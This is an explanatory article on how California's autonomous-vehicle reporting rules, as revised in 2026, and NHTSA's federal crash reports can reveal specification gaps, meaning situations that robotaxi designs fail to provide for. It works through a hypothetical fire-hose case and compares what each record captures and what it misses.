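# Disengagement reports and remote-assistance logs as evidence of specification gaps

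## What a specification gap is and which records can show one

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driving. Robotaxis use these systems, and in April 2026 California opened its roads to heavy trucks that use them. Problems often leave a record, such as when a test driver takes over, a car sends a remote worker a request for help, a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane and stays there, or a company reports a crash.

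Some of these events come from a broken part, and some from errors in the software's perception or prediction. Others happen because the designers made no provision for a situation or unwritten rule that the vehicle met on the road. That omission is a specification gap. Engineers look for gaps to close them, and regulators, city officials and reporters have to judge a company's claim to have closed one. All of them work from records that nobody designed for these purposes.

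### Terms and permits

The work that an ADS takes over has a formal name, the dynamic driving task: the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalized in April 2026, adds signalling, sounding the horn and gesturing to the list, and leaves out the choice of destination. It reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5 on a scale that SAE, an engineering society, maintains. At Level 3 a human must still be ready to drive after an alert. At Level 4 the system needs no human within set conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere a human could drive. (California relies on SAE's edition of April 2021. A reseller already lists a newer one, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), so the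 two sets of definitions may drift apart.)

Those set conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances the designers built the system for. A company might choose city streets below 45 miles an hour, by day or night, but not in snow. When the vehicle cannot or should not continue, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. California's definition of this condition mentions only crash risk, so a car stopped in a live traffic lane can meet it.

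Remote assistance is easy to confuse with remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while the ADS keeps driving, whereas a remote driver performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time.

California issues three kinds of permit for autonomous vehicles, and the records a vehicle leaves have depended partly on which permit covers it. Testing with a driver requires a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the road and the system and can take over at once. Driverless testing is done without that person. A company may not charge passengers under either testing permit, but it can sell rides under a deployment permit. A background paper for a legislative hearing, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), counts 36 companies with a permit to test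 with a driver and six that have received one to test without. Three have received a permit to deploy without a driver, and one of them, Cruise, later lost it.

The best-known California record is the disengagement report. Under the rules in force until April 2026, a disengagement was a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology failed or safe operation required it. The reports covered only vehicles on testing permits, so they excluded Waymo's commercial service, which was making over a million passenger trips a month in the state by September 2025.

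### Wanted, designed and actual

A specification gap is a situation, rule or priority that good driving must take into account but that the system's design omits or gets wrong. If the design omits a situation entirely, so that the system treats it as something else or has no suitable response, the gap is called an unmodelled situation.

The nearest engineering term is *insufficiency of specification*, from ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the safety of a vehicle in which every part works as built. The standard (ISO, 2022) uses the term for a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition on the road activates it. One of its examples is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because it was left out of the specification. The standard separates this from a *performance insufficiency*,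 a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way, such as too little computing power or a sensor with too short a range. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing such failures, gives an example of each: designers who specify too little braking for a scenario have made an error of specification, while an object detector that misses too many obstacles has a performance problem.

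Broken hardware and coding errors fall outside ISO 21448. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers them and assumes that the intended function is safe. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes this as the assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. A specification gap is a case where a system does carry out its design intent and is still unsafe.

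The match with ISO's term is close but not exact, because the standard is about hazards and its definitions are based on physical harm to people. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped because they could not rule out a crash, and then got in the way of fire crews. No one could show that this harmed a particular person. Good driving still required the cars to get out of the way, so the lack of any provision for doing so would be a specification gap, whether or not it met ISO's definition.

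Writers on AI safety make a similar distinction in more general terms, usually traced to a 2018 post by safety researchers at DeepMind, the AI company. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of system-safety engineers, credited DeepMind's blog with the terms "ideal" and "revealed" specification and said that the problem is not limited to machine learning or even to software. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the full set of terms using a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal* specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug quickly without breaking anything. The *design* specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalizes delay. The *revealed* specification is what the robot actually does.

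In this scheme, a specification gap is a difference between what people want and what the designers provided for, while performance insufficiencies and faults are differences between what the designers provided for and what the vehicle does. A record describes only what the vehicle did on one occasion. To call the event a specification gap, one also has to establish what good driving called for, which is sometimes easy, and what the design contained, which outsiders can seldom see. Machine learning makes the design harder to establish. If a system learned to drive partly from examples, its design specification includes a training objective and a large amount of data, and there may be no written rule to look up, even inside the company.

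### A fire hose across the street

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car comes round a corner and drives over a hose that firefighters have run across the street from a hydrant to a burning house. A good human driver would have stopped well short, seen that the street would stay closed for some time, and turned round, leaving room for the next engine.

The designers may never have considered hoses. In that case, the sensors detect something a few centimetres high, the software classifies it as minor debris, and the car follows its rule to cross minor debris slowly. Every component works as designed, but the car has met an unmodelled situation. Alternatively, the design may include a rule for hoses, but the camera system misidentified this one as a seam of tar at night on wet asphalt, which is a performance insufficiency. The third possibility is a fault, such as a stone having cracked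 the car's lidar (its laser range sensor) and left the car with no usable signal from the road ahead.

The same three causes can also make a car stop in front of the hose and stay there with a fire engine behind it. A car with no rule for hoses may register a blocked lane and have no response except to wait. A car that has the rule may mistake the hose for a kerb and look for a way round that does not exist. A car with a cracked lidar may detect the fault and come to a minimal risk condition, stopping near the hose only by coincidence.

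Gaps of priority are harder to spot. Suppose the design includes one rule against crossing fire hoses and another that requires the vehicle to clear the way for a fire engine with its siren on. Both rules are sound, but they conflict if the vehicle can only clear the street by driving over a hose. If nobody decided which rule takes priority in that case, or somebody decided wrongly, the design has a gap even though neither rule is missing.

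A specification gap can also cause a misreading. If the perception software's list of object types has no entry for a hose, the misreading comes from a gap in the requirements for that component, and a sharper camera will not help. ISO's definition covers this case because it extends to requirements that engineers derive for parts of the system. If the list has the entry but the software failed to match it to this hose, the cause is the software's performance.

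The label determines the repair and how many vehicles need it. A missing rule affects every car that runs the same software, including those that have not yet encountered a hose, whereas a cracked lidar affects only one car.

Koopman and Widen list real events that are just as ambiguous. Robotaxis dragged downed power lines and yellow emergency tape along a street, and one drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. Any of the three causes could explain such an event, and the description alone does not show which. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Federal investigators, quoted in the Assembly's paper, found that small rounding errors made a diagnostic function wrongly register a mismatch between the car's position and its map. The ADS shut itself off, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. It took an examination of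 the software to establish that the cause was a coding fault.

### Why designers leave things out

Competent designers miss such things partly because nobody ever wrote down much of what good drivers do. A traffic code can forbid driving over a fire hose, but it gives no guidance on how far away to wait, how to interpret a firefighter's wave, or when backing out of the street is better than staying. Legislators wrote for people who had ridden in cars since childhood and could fill in the rest. Designers have the same background, so they find it hard to list things they have never had to put into words.

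Safety engineering could once rely on the same common sense. Koopman and Widen point out that a conventional safety argument covers a system within stated conditions and often relies on a human operator, such as a pilot, to stay within them. Without a driver, someone has to anticipate each judgment of that kind and make it a requirement. Rudner and Toner add, more generally, that complex goals are hard to describe in simple mathematical terms and that systems meet situations no designer foresaw. They note that a vehicle can instead learn from recordings of human driving, which avoids the need to write down some of the requirements. This probably helps most with everyday courtesies, such as letting another car merge, and least with fire hoses, which appear in few recordings.

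*Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on specifying the behaviour of automated vehicles, attributes insufficiencies of specification to missing knowledge of what behaviour the environment requires. It also criticizes ISO 21448 for offering guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but no method for finding specification insufficiencies. That may be a little harsh, since the standard has a clause on identifying potential insufficiencies of both kinds, and its 2022 edition added one on monitoring vehicles already in use. But engineers still have to find the unknown requirements themselves, and much of that search has to happen on the road.

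Koopman and Widen argue that a car's design needs an acceptable response for when events push the car out of its operational design domain, since a fire can break out on the street where it is driving. A company that places active fire scenes outside that domain therefore needs a rule for how to leave one instead of a rule for how to drive near a hose, and the rule for leaving may also be missing.

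### The records, and who has to notice

Several kinds of record might show that a car encountered the hose. In April 2026, California replaced its disengagement reports with several narrower ones, two of which are most relevant here. A *system failure report* covers a takeover made because a malfunction or degradation kept the ADS from driving reliably. A *vehicle immobilization* report covers a driverless vehicle that stops in an active lane and stays there until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the scene or remotely. Since 2021, the federal road-safety agency NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order (SGO). Companies keep their own remote-assistance logs.

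| Record | Who writes it | What triggers an entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement report (California, until April 2026) | Company with a testing permit | Autonomous mode ends because the technology failed or safety required it | The DMV and the public |
| System failure report (California, from 2026) | Company | A test driver takes over after a malfunction or degradation | The DMV |
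| Immobilization report (California, from 2026) | Company | A driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and a human has to retrieve or drive it | The DMV |
| Federal crash report (SGO) | Company | A crash that meets the order's criteria | NHTSA; the public, with some details withheld |
| Remote-assistance log | Company | The vehicle requests help, or a remote worker steps in | The company; a regulator that obtains it |

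Every trigger in the table requires a person or a machine to notice something. A vehicle with a specification gap may detect nothing wrong, because detecting the problem would take information the design lacks. In the version where the car treats the hose as debris, the ADS finds no failure and sends no request, and there is no test driver. The car hits no person or other vehicle, and it does not stop. The firefighters may notice a drop in pressure, but they are busy with the fire. Unless one of them later complains, or the damage to the hose leads to a crash report, the event may leave no trace except in the car's own sensor data, which nobody has a reason to check.

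Officials have had the same trouble with conspicuous events. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV knew of vehicle immobilizations only through social media and the news before the 2026 rules. The paper also cites a January 2023 letter in which San Francisco's transportation authority described unplanned stops that appeared to last from minutes to hours. The reported stops were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports concerned late-night hours, when few people were around to see a stopped car, and many who did see one would not have thought to call 911.

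If the car stops at the hose instead, more people and systems can detect the problem, and how the stop is resolved determines which record it enters. If a remote assistant advises the car to back up and turn round, the stop appears only in the company's log. It counts as an immobilization if a technician has to come and drive the car away.

A test driver in the seat would recognize the problem at once. The old disengagement reports were useful for finding gaps because someone who knew the unwritten rules was watching. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped those reports because they included routine and precautionary interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The new system failure report covers malfunctions and degradation. An ADS that has no rule for hoses but otherwise works properly arguably has neither, so a test driver who brakes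 just before the hose may no longer generate a report.

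## California's disengagement reports and the records that replaced them in 2026

Under California's old rules, a test driver's takeover just before the fire hose would have led to a disengagement report. The state introduced these reports in 2014 and abolished them in April 2026. Anyone looking for specification gaps in California's records can now use the archived reports and several new kinds of record, which cover different events.

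### What the old rule required

California DMV's *Express Terms*, the marked-up text of the 2026 rules, shows the old wording next to the new. Under the old wording, a technical failure in a car with a test driver counted as a disengagement only if it was detected, and a safety takeover counted only if the driver had to switch the system off and take manual control immediately. In a driverless test car, a deactivation counted when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

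Takeovers for safety could expose specification gaps, because a company had to report them even when the ADS had no fault.

For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility) and stated whether the car could operate without a driver and whether it was doing so at the time. It also stated whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger ended autonomous mode. It described the facts that caused the disengagement, including weather, road surface, construction, emergencies and collisions, in language that a non-technical person could follow. A separate part of the report gave each vehicle's monthly miles in autonomous mode.

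Only the description could reveal a gap, and how much it revealed depended on the effort a company put into it. In an invented example, two companies report the same kind of takeover at a street closed for a market. One writes, "Car planned a path between two cones into the closed street; driver took over." The other writes, "Driver took over because of a motion planning discrepancy." The first entry suggests an unmodelled situation, and a reader could ask the company whether its system has any concept of a street closed by cones. The entry does not prove a gap, since the cameras may have missed the cones. The second entry mentions a software component but not the street, so a reader cannot tell that there was a closure.

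The reports were also slow to appear. Each one covered December 1 to November 30 and was due on January 1, and a company's first report could go back almost two years. The last batch came out on February 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the start of the period it covered. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the press release for that batch, gives the total distance as more than 9 million miles and warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

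According to the California State Assembly's paper, 4.192 million of those miles were driverless. Nearly half of the final year's testing was therefore done without a test driver, the person best placed to notice when the car broke an unwritten rule. Companies still had to report driverless cars' disengagements, but someone at a distance, or the car itself, first had to recognize that safety required one.

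The rule exempted deployed vehicles, so a mistake that required a report under a testing permit no longer required one once the company moved its cars to a deployment permit. This exemption mattered more every year as commercial service grew. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Legislators had noticed the problem by 2024. *CA AB3061*, a bill from that year, included a finding that the DMV neither collected nor reported data once a permit holder moved to deployment. It explained that the department had originally had privately owned cars in mind, before the industry turned to ride-hailing.

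### Why the DMV dropped the reports

In April 2025 the DMV still planned to keep disengagement reports and expand them. Its draft, which appears as deleted text in the *Express Terms*, would have made the reports monthly and added coordinates, the software version and the distance to the nearest intersection. Companies would have chosen a primary cause, and a secondary one if applicable, from a fixed list. The list included discrepancies in mapping, perception, prediction and motion planning, and conditions outside the operational design domain, such as an "emergency / anomalous incident condition". It had no entry for a missing rule, but a report with "motion planning" as the primary cause and "first responder" as the secondary one would still have been a good lead for someone looking for specification gaps.

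For driverless cars, the draft listed occurrences such as blocking an emergency vehicle or stopping on heavy rail tracks. The categories for classifying these occurrences included interventions by remote drivers and remote assistants, so some remote assistance would have appeared in a state record for the first time.

The DMV dropped this plan in December 2025. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) explains that commenters had warned of burdensome overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. They had asked for reports of system failures instead, and the department agreed.

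In the final statement of reasons published with the adopted rules, California DMV made the stronger claim that the old rule "required reporting any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

The old definition was narrower than "any deactivation". Companies did not have to report a driver switching to manual control at the end of a shift when nothing was wrong. The phrase fits the April 2025 draft much better, which would have counted a deactivation whenever the test driver "determines it to be appropriate". The department may have confused the two definitions, or it may have been describing what companies actually sent in, since a cautious company would report doubtful cases.

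The complaint about precautionary takeovers has more merit. A driver approaching the hose cannot wait to see whether the car will stop by itself, so some takeovers that seemed necessary at the time were not. A company could check afterwards by simulating what the car would have done. In the April 2025 draft, the DMV told companies to report disengagements regardless of how likely a crash was in their simulations, which suggests that it knew, or at least feared, that some companies were leaving takeovers out on this basis.

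The old reports are therefore a sample of takeovers that each company had already filtered, so a situation's absence from them is weak evidence that the cars handled it. The difference between the definition and the DMV's description of it also affects how much useful information the repeal removed. The old rule covered failures and takeovers that safety required, and the new one kept only the failures, so the lost reports include those in which the car worked as designed but the design was wrong. If the old rule had covered every deactivation, repealing it would have removed mostly noise.

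The DMV's case was reasonable for its own purposes. A regulator counting unreliable systems is better off without takeovers by nervous drivers, and the old reports had a bad reputation as a measure of safety because people used them to calculate miles per disengagement. Someone looking for specification gaps can tolerate much more noise, because one well-described takeover can expose a missing rule even if ninety-nine others were unnecessary.

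### Who now reports what

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the announcement of the adopted rules, promised "broader data reporting". Reporting is broader in one respect, because companies must now report regularly to the state on vehicles in commercial service. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the companies, sets out their reporting duties, which depend on the permit.

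| Record | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, for vehicles whose user must be ready to take over |
| Immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Police notices | Within 24 or 72 hours | Within 24 or 72 hours | Within 24 or 72 hours |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

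Companies must also send the DMV their federal crash reports, whatever permit they hold. For most periodic reports, a company with nothing to report must state that explicitly, so the department can distinguish a month with no reportable events from a missing report.

The monthly duties began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. The last disengagement reports cover takeovers only through November 30, 2025, so those in the following nearly nine months seem to have gone unreported to the state. The annual report covering them would have been due in January 2027, but the requirement ended before then.

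### System failures

Companies must report certain takeovers as system failures, including those in which the test driver brings the car to a safe stop. A malfunction in the ADS or another vehicle system counts if it keeps the ADS from driving reliably on a sustained basis. Situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited" also count.

If "malfunction" is read narrowly, the rule does not cover specification gaps, and the DMV's remarks about precautionary interventions support this reading. The word can also be read more broadly, because a system that cannot handle closed streets is hardly driving reliably, and the official list of causes includes construction, weather and the actions of other road users, none of which is a component failure. Two companies could read the rule differently in good faith, and one would report takeovers that the other left out.

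The report contains little detail. The rule requires a date, a time, coordinates to four decimal places (about ten metres) and a plain-language description of the underlying causes. But the spreadsheet that companies fill in, California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025), has a single column for causes, where they enter numbers from 1 to 9, such as 1 for "software issue", 2 for "hardware issue" and 6 for "construction". The accompanying dictionary also specifies plain language, but the spreadsheet has no separate column for a narrative.

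An entry of "1" could mean almost anything. An entry of "1, 6" is more promising because a reader might be able to identify the work zone from the coordinates and time, but it still doesn't show what the car did there.

The spreadsheet also has no column for the vehicle's identity, which makes it harder to separate specification gaps from faults. Ten failures at ten work zones suggest a damaged sensor if they all happened in one car, but something the whole fleet shares if they happened in ten. The DMV can request more information, including sensor data and camera footage from up to 30 seconds before an event, but it first has to decide that an entry in the spreadsheet warrants a request.

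### Immobilizations

A stop in an active lane counts as an immobilization only if the driverless vehicle cannot continue the dynamic driving task and needs a human to retrieve or drive it.

For each immobilization, the company reports the date, time, coordinates, vehicle, speed limit and number of minutes the vehicle stood before a human drove it. It also reports what was tried first (the ADS, remote assistance or something else) and how the vehicle finally left. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) adds codes for blocking an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, stopping on rail tracks, interfering with an active emergency, and multi-vehicle stops. The last code applies when vehicles from the same manufacturer become immobilized at the same time and block a lane within 50 metres of each other.

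These fields are richer than anything in the old reports. A disengagement report located an event on "a street", whereas an immobilization report locates it to within about ten metres at a stated minute. If a car stopped at the hose and a technician had to fetch it, a reader could match the entry with the fire department's log and reconstruct much of what happened. The multi-vehicle code is useful too. Several cars from one company that stop together at the same place are unlikely to have suffered separate hardware faults, so their entries deserve attention first, although a lost communications link could also stop them all. (Cars stranded a block apart would probably fall outside the 50 metres.)

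Yet the form has no field for the cause of a stop, though it covers the consequences in detail. A company has to write a narrative only if it selects "other", which is allowed only when none of the four codes applies. If a fire hose causes a car to get stuck at a fire scene, the company selects the code for interfering with an emergency and need not mention the hose. Companies were at least asked to describe the cause in the old reports, though their free-text descriptions were often poor.

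When the DMV consulted on its draft of December 2025, San Francisco's municipal transportation agency welcomed the new fields but saw further weaknesses (SFMTA, 2025). It asked the department to delete the word "active" before "travel lane", because companies would decide for themselves what it meant, including whether the apron in front of a fire station counted when no engine was leaving. The adopted rule kept the word. The agency also doubted that companies could judge whether their cars were interfering with an emergency. It described an incident in which cars came too close to an emergency scene, and the explanation given for their not leaving was that the responders and their equipment were too close to the cars.

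SFMTA's most important objection concerned remote assistance. A car waiting for a response to its request for help may not count as unable to continue, and the rule sets no limit on how long it can wait. The agency suggested that such a car could block a lane for 10, 20 or 30 minutes without anyone having to report it. The template confuses matters by listing "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as a way for an immobilized vehicle to leave, because under the rule's definition a car that leaves this way was never immobilized. The option may be left over from the abandoned 2025 draft, which also included it.

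If companies follow the definition, the number of immobilizations will depend heavily on how good their remote assistants are. If two fleets met the same number of situations that their designs do not cover, the one with quicker and better-equipped remote staff would report fewer. So a fall in the count is poor evidence that a company has closed any gaps.

### Hard braking

A braking event is reportable when the ADS, driving on a public road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) by braking at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. Braking at 5 metres per second squared for half a second removes only 2.5 metres per second, so a reportable event must involve harder or longer braking than these minimums. A steady 6 metres per second squared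 for half a second would be just enough.

The DMV's interest in braking comes from rear-end collisions, which made up 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the department from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited in the Assembly's paper. In 2023, federal investigators looked into inappropriate hard braking by Cruise's cars, and closed the case the following year after a software recall.

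For each event, the company reports the place and time, the vehicle, the loss of speed and the type of object the ADS perceived as the reason to brake. The rule's examples of object types include another vehicle, a vulnerable road user and "no recognized object". That last value could be the most useful entry in all the new reports. The car may have braked for a shadow, which is a performance problem, but it may also have met something solid for which its software had no category.

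SFMTA pointed out that hard braking can reflect an excellent response to something nobody could have foreseen, or a failure to slow down earlier when a prudent driver would have. A missing rule can cause the second kind. For example, a car with no rule for slowing down near a crowd outside a stadium will sometimes brake hard when a person steps out. A cluster of such events at one address would be a reason to look for a missing rule.

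The thresholds exclude much of the driving where such clusters might appear. SFMTA asked the DMV to reconsider the speed threshold because the largest share of the state's automated driving had taken place in San Francisco, where few roads are that fast. Vehicles on deployment permits, which include Waymo's commercial fleet, do not have to report braking at all.

### Police notices and miles

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle apparently break the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. (The starting date is July 1 in the rule and the DMV's memo, but January 1 in the Assembly's paper.) The officer confirms that the autonomous technology was engaged and records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving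 it, or within 24 hours if the officer judged the driving dangerous and marked the notice for priority review.

This is the only one of the new records that starts with someone outside the company, so it does not depend on the car detecting a problem or the company classifying one. It does require an officer to be present and to see a violation of a written law. Many specification gaps concern unwritten rules, so an officer may have no violation to cite when a car stops legally but in everybody's way.

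SFMTA expected officers to issue few notices because the draft form relied mainly on a general narrative, which an officer might have to return to the station to write. The agency would have preferred tick boxes like those on ordinary traffic tickets. Its concern is understandable, but tick boxes would make the notices much less useful for finding specification gaps. A box for "Failed to obey officer" would record the violation, but a sentence or two of description would be needed to show that the officer was standing in the lane with one arm raised and the car steered round him.

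Such cases seem to happen. SFMTA wrote that motorcycle police and traffic control officers often reported cars pulling around them as they tried to close a lane, and that this was hard to document.

The mileage reports give each vehicle's miles in autonomous mode, with driver-supervised and driverless testing listed separately, but they don't record events. The miles are a rough measure of how much opportunity the cars had to encounter something new. SFMTA wanted them broken down by county and large city, but the DMV did not add this, so a company whose cars spent the month on an empty desert highway can report the same mileage as one whose cars spent it in Chinatown.

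### Three invented events

Three cases make the blind spots easier to see. In the first, a test driver stops a car that is working as designed but is about to enter a closed street. In the second, a driverless car stops at a double-parked van and moves off a few minutes later on a remote assistant's advice. In the third, a driverless car passes between two cones and drives the full length of a closed street without touching anything.

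| Record | Driver stops a working car | Remote advice frees a stopped car | Car drives on wrongly and hits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old disengagement report | Yes, if safety required the takeover | No | No |
| System failure report | Probably not | No | No |
| Immobilization report | No | Probably not | No |
| Hard-braking report | No | Only if the car braked hard enough, on a fast enough road, during testing | No |
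| Police notice | No | Only if an officer sees a violation | Only if an officer sees a violation |
| Mileage report | Distance only | Distance only | Distance only |

The clear loss is the record of the test driver's takeover, in which the old rule would have required the company to describe the closed street. Braking reports do not replace that record, because they cover braking by the ADS and here the driver braked.

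The stop behind the van would not have appeared in state records before 2026, and mostly still would not. Under the old rule, companies reported deactivations of autonomous mode, and a car stays in that mode when it follows a remote assistant's advice. If the advice had failed, the company's immobilization report would have listed remote assistance among the efforts to move the car. State records therefore include some cases where remote assistance failed but almost none where it succeeded, even though a success can reveal the same specification gap.

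The drive through the closed street would not have been recorded under the old rule either, unless somebody had intervened. Police notices have helped slightly. A bystander can also complain through the California DMV's online form, *Report an Autonomous Vehicle Incident or Safety Concern*, or to the federal road-safety agency, but only if they know the car did something wrong and care enough to report it.

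The 2026 rules allow the DMV to send a company a preliminary information notice after a credible report from an agency, a member of the public or a public website. The department can then ask the company to identify every incident of the same type, explain what contributed to it, and provide video, the software version and any steps taken to prevent more. Someone looking for specification gaps would want much the same information, and none of the regular reports contains all of it. Incidents without a crash can also have serious consequences for a company. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways over construction-zone incursions, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the recent encounters on one freeway had involved no injuries or collisions.

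### Public access and the Utilities Commission's reports

It is unclear whether the public will be able to read the new reports, as it could the old ones. The DMV's memo sets deadlines for submitting the reports to the department but none for publishing them. The state figures reported in the trade press in November 2026 were still crash counts. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), an article for truckers, cites a "California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Dashboard" that listed 572 crashes for the year up to November 19, 536 of them involving Waymo vehicles. None of the three invented events would appear in such a count.

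The California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether companies may run commercial robotaxi services, also collects data from the operators every quarter. Platform Aeronaut (2026), a website that compiles these filings, uses them to count each operator's trips and identify its vehicles in service. It had filings for the first two quarters of 2026, but some were incomplete and the public versions were redacted. The site therefore presents its vehicle counts as evidence about fleet size and does not claim that every listed car was active.

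Trip and vehicle counts alone are of little use for finding specification gaps. However, the Commission's reporting requirements do appear to cover stopped vehicles, since SFMTA noted that the DMV's revised immobilization rules had moved closer to them and asked for further alignment to spare companies duplicate work. Some duplication would help in finding gaps. If both sets of reports become public with enough detail to match individual stops, a stop reported to the Commission but not to the DMV could be one that the company resolved by remote advice, or one in a lane that it did not consider active.

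## Federal crash reports: what the narratives show and leave out

Most of California's new reports consist of codes and coordinates. Federal crash reports also contain a narrative, in which the company describes in its own words what happened before, during and after a collision. These narratives are now the main public source of free-text descriptions of what automated vehicles encounter on the road. But companies write them only after a crash, and they decide how much of the situation to describe.

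### What companies must report

Companies file these reports under the Standing General Order (SGO). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. It applies to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers, suppliers, software developers and robotaxi operators. (The order also covers driver-assistance systems that need a human to watch the road throughout, under narrower criteria.)

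The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The automated vehicle does not have to touch anything. A collision between two other vehicles counts if the automated vehicle's braking or steering contributed to it, or allegedly did. The ADS must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end.

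A company must report a crash within five days if someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle needed a tow. This applies regardless of whose vehicle or injury it was. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and ran into a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarizes the report Waymo had to file, which includes the pedestrian's serious injury even though the Waymo never touched her.

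Companies must include other crashes in a report due by the 15th of the following month if they expect more than $1,000 in property damage. They must also include crashes with less expected damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

The deadlines start when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a complaint, even if it hasn't verified the facts. If a car drives over a fire hose and splits it, the crash becomes reportable as soon as the fire department complains to the company, even if the hose cost less than $1,000. If the hose is undamaged, the incident doesn't count as a crash and the company doesn't have to report it.

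Many breaches of unwritten rules cause no damage, so crash reports don't record them. Haddad (2026), in *Driverless cars don't need to be in a crash*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, describes streets in his neighbourhood with room for one car at a time, where drivers use hand signals to settle who backs up. He writes that Waymos stall there and leave the human drivers to turn round. His account would be a useful lead for someone looking for specification gaps.

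### Fields and redactions

The public files give the company, the vehicle's make and model, the month, the type of road, what the vehicle collided with and the narrative, according to NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The agency also adds an identifier that links crashes involving the same vehicle; California's spreadsheet for system failures has no such identifier.

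Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. These are the fields that someone looking for specification gaps needs most. The version helps establish whether a crash happened before or after a software update, and the operational design domain entry shows whether the designers intended the car to operate there. To withhold parts of the narrative, a company must bracket the specific passages and justify the claim in a letter. NHTSA keeps a properly claimed passage out of the public file until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

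Public narratives also have blanks in place of street names and the day of the month. An analyst who knows the junction's name can look up its lane markings, signals and sight lines, and check whether other automated cars have had trouble there. Waymo named the junction, Bundy Drive at West Olympic Boulevard, when it reported a December 2024 crash to California, so anyone who finds a promising federal narrative from California should look for a state report of the same crash.

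First reports often contain little detail because companies have only five days to file them. A company must update a five-day report when it receives materially new information for certain fields, including the narrative, but NHTSA does not require it to seek out that information. The order does not require updates to monthly reports, so if engineers work out in March that a minor crash in January came from a missing rule, the public narrative can stay as it was. Companies that file late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

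### What the 2025 amendment removed

Before June 2025, a company had to report any ADS crash that caused property damage. The $1,000 threshold has applied since then, except to single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, so it mainly excludes crashes in which another road user hits the automated vehicle and does little damage.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurance industry's research institute (IIHS), illustrates the old rule with a vehicle that scrapes its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. This example illustrates the change poorly because no other vehicle is involved, and as the order is worded, the company would still have to report any damage. A better example would be a delivery van that rolls into the back of a waiting robotaxi at walking pace and cracks a plastic trim panel.

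IIHS also points out that driverless vehicles carry expensive sensors that a light knock can damage, which pushes small crashes over the reporting threshold. Whether a minor collision gets reported now depends partly on which part of the vehicle is hit and what equipment the company has mounted there. A fleet with cheaper hardware could have the same collisions and report fewer of them.

The amendment also reduced the number of reports in other ways. When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, usually only one has to report. Companies no longer file updates at fixed intervals when they have nothing new, or monthly reports when they have had no crashes. In the federal data, unlike California's, a month without crashes therefore looks the same as one in which the company forgot to report.

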